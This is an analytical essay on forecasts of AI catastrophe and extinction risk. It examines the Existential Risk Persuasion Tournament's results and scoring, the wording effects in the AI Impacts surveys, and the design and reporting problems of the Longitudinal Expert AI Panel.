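The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but the same article reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it says took part. Williams, who wrote about the tournament's biological questions with the institute, gives the correct split and describes the recruitment. The superforecasters had either received that label in a 2015 study or done very well in later short-range tournaments. The organisers recruited experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

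The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement. Karger points out that selection may also have worked in the other direction, since the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong.

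The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants had to forecast the main existential risks, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. For dates up to 2030, the organisers could reward accuracy once the outcomes were known. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' forecasts. They also paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

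The tournament avoided one problem with reciprocal scoring by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Participants therefore had no need to disguise one as the other. However, the reciprocal score depended only on the predictions about other people, so it gave participants no direct financial reason to think hard about their own forecasts for 2100.

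Forecasters had only a tiny incentive to answer zero on the 2030 extinction question. Under a Brier score, an expert who believed the risk was 0.02% would gain less than a ten-millionth of the prize by reporting zero. Astral Codex Ten similarly concludes that bad incentives probably don't explain the low forecasts in the tournament as a whole.

### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the median final forecasts that Hadshar reports for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

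| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' extinction forecast was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The groups therefore disagreed most about the near future in relative terms, although the gap in percentage points widened with time. Karger explains that the ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do, since the expected damage differs by the same factor. The absolute probabilities matter more to a government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, because only the superforecasters' median for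 2100 meets that target.

Across all causes, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. But both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk from a long record of impacts, but they have no comparable record for extinction from AI.

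Participants who forecast high risk from AI also tended to forecast high risk from nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that their answers reflected a general view of how fragile civilisation is, as well as their knowledge of AI.

The two groups were much closer on how fast AI would develop than on what effects it would have. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

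In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that general AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1%, from 0.225% among the same people in the tournament, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so disagreement about whether general AI would arrive by 2070 explains only a small part of the ratio between them. The comparison is approximate because the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

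### Why discussion changed so little

In the first, private forecasts, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.62 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Both groups had lowered their forecasts, so the superforecasters ended up further from the experts' original median.

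Karger puts little weight on this movement. It is statistically significant by a conventional test only if the forecasts are independent, and they were not, because the participants had argued with one another for months. News about AI safety during the tournament may also have affected the experts. Commenters on the institute's announcement also note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can move when people leave even if nobody changes their mind.

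Some of the discussions were poor. Karger recalls an expert who relied on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither made any progress. Peter McCluskey, an unusually worried superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers should have concentrated the discussion on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would surpass people, instead of spreading it over 59 questions. Many of the superforecasters he met assumed that recent progress was just the latest hype. He cited existing research on causality to one who doubted that an AI could ever understand it, and made some headway.

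Other participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the subject in the meantime, and never forming a connection with any of the dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames on their team. Better discussions might have produced more agreement, but the institute's later project also produced little, even though it brought worried and sceptical people together for much closer discussion.

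Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. People who weighed the evidence impartially should have moved toward each other over four months, but those who look for evidence that supports what they already think may not, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. As support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

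The first of these findings has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to look harmless until it is powerful enough to escape control should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. Sempere complains that such views can't be disproved until the disaster happens. That makes them hard to test, but it doesn't show that the people who hold them reason badly. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, because the tournament could check them against what other participants forecast.

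### The link between intersubjective accuracy and low forecasts

Intersubjective accuracy is how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. In the XPT, participants who were better at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scores, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their group, the median was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

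Hadshar argues that if people who predict others well also predict distant events well, these lower forecasts deserve more weight. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody has shown this for long-range ones. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their colleagues' opinions.

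The scoring could also favour low forecasts. Suppose participants assume the experts agree with them, and the penalty is the squared distance from the experts' median of 3%, as is usual in reciprocal scoring. A participant who believes the risk is zero and guesses zero gets a penalty of 0.0009, while one who believes it is 20% and guesses 20% gets 0.0289, which is 32 times as much. If the tournament's penalty worked like this, worried participants who assumed others shared their views would score badly whether or not they were right about AI. Worried participants did overestimate other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation. The low forecasts of the best reciprocal scorers are therefore weak evidence that the true risk is low.

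### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved by mid-2025. These concerned AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that happened. The first three are language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

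| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four events depended largely on how quickly language models improved. If that makes them closer to a single event, the results favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of only two to four.

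Judging the groups on AI alone would also run into the forecaster's dilemma, because people who expect rapid progress in everything look prescient wherever progress is rapid. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

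The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

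Even after months of research and discussion, however, the typical participant did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend, though many of the questions suited such rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

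The institute also tested whether accuracy on these questions correlated with beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants and the least accurate quarter held similar views on extinction.

### Do the results discredit either side?

The superforecasters underestimated AI, which is some reason to think their 0.38% forecast of extinction is too low. Anyone who gave a low forecast mainly because they expected AI to progress slowly should now raise it. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median rose only to 1% even on the assumption that general AI would arrive by 2070. Most of their confidence must have rested on other beliefs, for instance that people would regulate dangerous systems or that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and an AI's score on a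 mathematics test is almost no evidence about either.

Some of the superforecasters may have a general habit of underestimating change, which could explain their mistakes about AI and would also have affected their forecasts about a world with general AI. But the same habit helped them forecast climate technology, and the experts underestimated AI too.

The case against the high estimates relies on how the organisers recruited experts, on the link between reciprocal scores and low forecasts, and on the worried participants' mistaken beliefs about what others thought. These are reasons to suspect bias, but none is a comparison of an extinction forecast with an outcome. The experts also did better on the AI results, which makes it harder to dismiss them as people who exaggerate what AI can do.

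The missing correlation doesn't show who is right about AI risk, because the test had little chance of finding one. When Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups' median short-range forecasts were very similar. People who make the same short-range forecasts get the same scores, whichever of them is right about extinction. Karger predicted before the scoring that the results would be muddled for this reason. Researchers should expect a correlation near zero whether the true risk is 0.1% or 10%.

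Even the final outcome would be poor evidence of which group forecast better. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would not cause extinction by 2100 was 99.6%, and the experts' was 97%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

The results weaken the argument that the superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust because superforecasters are more accurate. On these questions they were no more accurate than the experts, and on AI they did worse. When the tournament report came out in 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, cut his own estimate of the risk from 33% to between 20% and 25%, partly out of respect for the participants' track records. The later scores give someone in his position less reason to defer to the superforecasters, though they don't show that 33% was right.

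Analysts who need a number can use both groups' forecasts. Matt Clancy did so in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of biological catastrophes. He calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for that danger but warns that they may be wrong. His results depended heavily on which group he believed. Karger considers this dependence the most useful thing to learn from such an exercise, since a conclusion that holds at both 0.3% and 3% is much safer than one that holds at only one.

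The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one. Either answer would be better evidence about the speed of AI development than about its danger.

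### Sempere's doubts about superforecasters

Besides the lack of feedback on distant questions, Sempere worries that superforecasters learned their skills during what he considers a time of comparative technological stagnation. He suspects that they adapted to it much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. The tournament gives this some support, since the superforecasters were too cautious about AI, where the world was changing fastest, and McCluskey's account suggests that many of them reasoned from earlier waves of hype.

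He also notes that the conclusions depend on which good forecasters the organisers choose. Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects much more technological change from AI than the institute's superforecasters do. Forecasters with strong records on short-range questions can therefore hold very different views of the long run, and the reported view of superforecasters partly depends on who agreed to take part.

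The best evidence that long-range forecasting is not hopeless comes from a 2023 paper on slow-moving variables in world politics, which Sempere himself cites. Experts forecasting 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07, whereas always saying 50% would score 0.25. Tetlock had written in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

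The score of 0.07 is less impressive than it looks. If about 7.6% of the events happened, someone who knew only that frequency and gave every event a 7.6% chance would score the same. The result shows that people can forecast slow change over decades, perhaps mostly by expecting little of it. Extinction through AI would be a sudden break, so this result doesn't answer Sempere's objection.

Sempere acknowledges that the same problem applies to the alternatives. Scenario planning can depend even more on knowing in advance what form events will take, and people may not be able to tell when none of their scenarios fits. He also cites Dan Luu's review of futurists' past predictions, which found that the most accurate futurists knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly. This evidence suggests giving technical knowledge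 of AI more weight than it gets in a short-range political tournament, and giving less weight to simple theories of doom or steady progress.

### Recht's objection to the numbers

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, objects to numerical forecasts of doom in general. He argues that charts, numbers and simulations lend "illusory objectivity" to old fears about the end of the world. He compares AI forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that used a computer model to support warnings of collapse. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, who calls such assessments "technologies of hubris" because they turn political choices into technical ones and exclude people without the approved expertise. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz's argument that more science tends to prolong political disputes, since each side can always find something new to contest.

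Recht mainly criticizes computer models and AI scenarios, but a median of 0.38% could be criticized in the same way. Its two significant figures make it look like a measurement, which can be very misleading, as the tournament's own survey of the public shows. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The researchers then showed them eight or ten examples of events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000.

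Karger does not know which answer is closer to what these people believe. Reference points can help. When he asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, she first said less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But in a follow-up survey without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number offered. The institute had not tried this experiment on superforecasters or experts, who may be less easily swayed because they are more used to small probabilities. Even so, a small fraction of the public's shift would matter more than the whole gap between 0.38% and 3%.

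Karger's best reply to objections like Recht's is that policymakers already rely on forecasts, and that leaving them unstated does not make them more objective or democratic. He recalls that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Without the number, a listener would probably have assumed a far lower one. A stated probability also gives outsiders something definite to challenge. The tournament's published results include a large disagreement between two groups of informed people, which makes it harder for either group to claim that science has settled the question.

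This reply works for forecasts that organisers publish with their spread and with evidence of how easily they change. It works less well when a single median circulates without either. Recht's use of Sarewitz also fits what happened, since four months of evidence and argument left the two sides almost as far apart as before. Yet the participants largely agreed on priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The only exception among the spending questions came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks. They put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

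Recht also complains that AI forecasts are "design documents" that repeat what technology companies plan to do and have the money to do. This is partly true of forecasts of AI's abilities, and it is a reason to take them seriously, because a well-funded plan is good evidence of what will exist in a few years. The tournament's participants might have done better if they had given such plans more weight. The median superforecaster predicted that the largest AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, and the median expert predicted about $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leaked figure of $63 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low.

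## Expert surveys and panels: how wording and resolution rules shape the answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took months of its participants' time. Surveys reach many more people, but each respondent may spend only minutes answering, and many have never tried to put a number on the event. Under these conditions, a question's wording can change the answer by decades.

### The AI Impacts surveys

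The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. Alexander describes the first two in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2016 Grace emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered. In 2022 she put the same questions to a new sample, and about 740 (17%) answered. A third survey followed in 2023. A fourth, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

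*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that respondents to the 2023 survey gave three points for each milestone, each pairing a year with a probability, rather than a whole curve of probabilities over time. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points and combined the curves into one.

Fitting a gamma curve to survey answers can produce dates that nobody gave. A researcher might give a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 25 years and 30% within 50 years. A gamma curve that fits these answers closely does not reach 50% until well over a century from now. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never happen.

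The choice between a mean and a median affects the combined curve just as it affects single probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. The published range around a date shows how uncertain the respondents said they were. Readers can mistake it for a margin of error, but it would not shrink to nothing if ten times as many people answered.

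### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

Grace's team asked about dates in two ways. In 2023, half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years ("fixed years"), and the other half gave the years by which it would have certain probabilities ("fixed probabilities"). Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both questions. But in 2016, the typical answer was 2020 when the researchers asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of passing an image-classification milestone, and still only 50% when they asked for the probability by 2026.

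*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, found an effect of this kind in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Earlier research did not clearly show which format is more accurate, so the researchers averaged the two. Averaging is a reasonable way to avoid choosing, but it makes the published date depend on an equal weighting that no evidence supports.

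The question format can affect whether expert opinion seems to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) compared the answers that the same group of researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. The difference was statistically significant when they gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but not when they gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). Splitting a small sample in half makes such results unreliable, and tests on the combined curves found no significant change. Still, a team that had used only fixed years could have reported a shift in expert opinion.

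The largest gap came from two descriptions of human-level AI. Respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. After a list of particular occupations, respondents were asked when machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138, 77 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

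Alexander suspects that many respondents had no clear opinion and formed one as they read. People who design vision software or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will replace all workers. After just considering particular jobs, they might have pictured the hardest ones to automate, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to skip over. Most of them would not have defended either 2061 or 2138 as their belief.

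The forecasts of narrower milestones also suggest improvised answers. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey after the release of ChatGPT, he judged that the median forecasts had been too early for six milestones and too late for six others, which looks impressive. The 2022 respondents did much worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than their median forecasts and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. They also expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

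Alexander suggests that whenever people are asked, they choose a distance that sounds right, such as five years for something moderately hard. If so, the expected dates should have moved back by six years between the surveys, whereas they should not have moved at all if people had fixed dates in mind. The median movement was three years, so the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may depend heavily on the year Grace asked.

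### Very small probabilities

Small probabilities are harder to report than dates, which have a natural unit. A respondent who thinks extinction is very unlikely has to choose between 1%, 0.01% and one in a billion, with little everyday practice at telling them apart. People also tend to round survey answers to multiples of 5 or 10 percentage points, except near the ends of the scale, so "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely but possible".

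*Public opinion about existential risk* reports an online survey of 395 Americans, whose median probabilities of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. These answers are fairly consistent with each other. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 5% over a century would add up to about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500, and the lower 50-year answer makes sense if people expect the danger to grow. But this consistency doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since answers a thousand times lower could be just as consistent.

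People hold their probability estimates only weakly. In a survey of the public run alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimates fell sharply after respondents saw examples of unlikely events. But the researchers changed the answer format from percentages to "1 in X" at the same time, so it is unclear whether the format or the examples caused the drop.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament report disagreed about whether the "1 in X" format or the examples shown with it had lowered people's answers. One blamed the format, because people see "1 in X" mostly in discussions of lotteries and lightning, and percentages mostly in discussions of elections. To that commenter, 0.1% feels low but one in a thousand feels high. Another blamed the examples and proposed a test in which some people would see rare events described in percentages,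 and others would see common events, such as a coin landing tails, described as "1 in 2". If the format is responsible, the second group should still give much lower answers.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and on experts, who had mostly formed views before the tournament. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large, given how much the public's answers had shifted. Suppose a change of format divided the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by a thousand and the experts' 3% by ten thousand. Both would then be three or four in a million, and the disagreement the tournament is known for would disappear, though nobody has shown that this would happen.

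*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, since readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500. A common denominator avoids this by turning 3% and 0.38% into 3,000 and 380 in 100,000. This advice is for people who read probabilities and may not apply to people who produce them. Until someone tests it on forecasters, survey organisers could randomly assign the format and publish the results for each format, as AI Impacts does with years and probabilities.

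### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP partly to fix the weaknesses of one-off surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly waves, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

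Each wave of LEAP has five or six questions with background data and written resolution criteria. Experts earn $2,000 a year for full participation and can win prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The organisers plan to run LEAP for at least three years and repeat some questions every year to see whether the same people change their minds.

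The panel is broader than a list of conference authors, but its members are still volunteers. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those the organisers first set out to recruit and 28% of those who answered. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the first group and 8% of the second. The organisers gave over-represented groups less weight and found that the main results hardly changed. This weighting corrects for characteristics they measured, but not for a difference between, say, economists who find AI interesting enough to answer a monthly survey and economists who don't.

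For many quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile instead of a single number. LEAP scores these with a rule that penalises errors unequally. For the 25th percentile, the penalty for each unit the forecast is too high is three times the penalty for each unit it is too low. Forecasters therefore minimise their expected penalty by honestly reporting the value they think has a 25% chance of being too high. The percentiles also let the organisers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Each accounted for about half the total variation across the first three waves.

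Background data can influence answers as much as wording does. Panellists who were asked about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the true figure was 5.7%. Someone who started from 2% and expected use to double would have answered 4%, so the baseline may explain part of the error.

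In spring 2026 the organisers asked about general AI. They defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

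The institute's heading for this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the assumption. Someone with exactly the median views gives general AI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. A footnote in the same article also defines general AI differently, as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and the article doesn't show how much the dates depend on the definition.

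Experts and superforecasters agree much more in LEAP than they did in the 2022 tournament, and both groups have raised their expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and the Industrial Revolution is 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The organisers consider the question too subjective to resolve, so they will not score the answers.

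In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without any assumption about progress. Both LEAP medians are lower, even though AI advanced quickly in between, which suggests that the choice of experts affects such medians at least as much as new developments in AI do.

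### The three scenarios

LEAP's organisers misreported a question from its first wave that many readers cared about. They had written three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Under rapid progress, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. Moderate progress lies in between.

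Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for the progress made. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The first version of the paper, released on 10 November 2025, reported these percentages as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress, which panellists had not given.

Critics on an online forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it. Both should forecast a 23% share, but the first gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning the vote, and the second gives it no chance.

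The answer can also differ from the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and that 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens but 10% will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. LEAP scores point estimates by squared error, so the best answer is the average share:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%.

This is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It equals the probability of rapid progress only if panellists make no mistakes, or if their mistakes cancel out.

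By early December the organisers had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but they could not correct the answers. The scenarios ran to several pages, and a superforecaster who took part said afterwards that he had misread the question. If the organisers could confuse a vote share with a probability, many panellists probably did too, so the 23% is likely to be an average of answers to different questions.

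Another criticism was that even the slow scenario described considerable progress, so panellists who expected less had no option that fit. One of the paper's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. This is a fair defence of the scoring, but "slow" then combines people who expected stagnation with people who expected AI to take over much routine programming. The label may also have made that much progress seem like the minimum.

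The organisers had good reason to ask about votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a direct question could then never be scored. They also argued that forecasting the panel's verdict separates an expert's own stubbornness from what colleagues will conclude. But a single number can't separate the two, because a low answer may reflect doubts about the technology or about the panel. It would help to ask for both. The 2022 tournament did this by collecting people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. Panellists could give their own unscored probability of each scenario, then a scored probability that it will win the most votes.

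### A judge, a panel or a threshold

The spring 2026 question about general AI avoids the confusion over shares, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. It still combines a forecast of technology with a forecast of opinion. If A is the event that general AI exists by the deadline, the correct answer is

P(A) × P(majority agrees if A) + P(not A) × P(majority agrees if not A).

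When a question resolves on whether a panel announces that general AI has arrived, panellists can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely general AI is. A panellist who gives it an 88% chance, and expects the panel to announce it 90% of the time if it has arrived and 5% of the time if it hasn't, should answer 80%. A panellist who gives it only a 70% chance should also answer 80% if they expect those rates to be 98% and 38%.

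| Who or what settles the question | Example | What forecasters must predict besides the technology | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named judge | Nick Bostrom affirms that general AI exists | One person's standards and willingness to speak | The judge may be eccentric, silent or unavailable |
| A panel vote | Most LEAP panellists agree that it exists | Who will be on the panel and how they will interpret the definition | Members may share a mistake, and the panel may change or close |
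| A measurable threshold | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | How the test will change and who will report results | The measure may miss what people care about |

A panel has an advantage over a single judge because one member's peculiar standards hardly affect the result, but forecasters must then also consider who will be on the panel. Panellists read in the scenario question that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% were economists, but among the 339 experts the figures were 22% and 20%. If those professions see progress differently in 2030, the outcome could depend on which mixture votes. The problem is much worse for a deadline of 2100. LEAP has promised only three years of surveys, so panellists are forecasting the opinions of people who haven't been chosen yet, some of whom haven't been born.

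Thresholds remove most of this uncertainty but can exclude events the question was meant to capture. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the models had already been released. The organisers were right to apply the rule as written, but a forecaster who foresaw government intervention gets no credit for it yet.

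A measure can also be discontinued before forecasts are scored. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse, participants forecast how OpenAI would grade the dangers of its own models. OpenAI dropped one of the four risk categories during the year, so nobody could score the forecasts for it. The other three depended on OpenAI's judgement of itself. Some participants lowered their forecasts because they expected OpenAI to avoid giving itself a bad grade. The Bostrom question requires the same kind of guess about a judge.

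### How the forecasts have fared

AI Digest ran the 2025 survey and recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and social-media account. Most respondents had fairly little professional experience, and they expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI reports.

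| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
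| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, given how far most of the scores moved, though the survey's organisers updated some baselines after OpenAI's o3 model had raised them. The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because its baseline was out of date. The companies' combined revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

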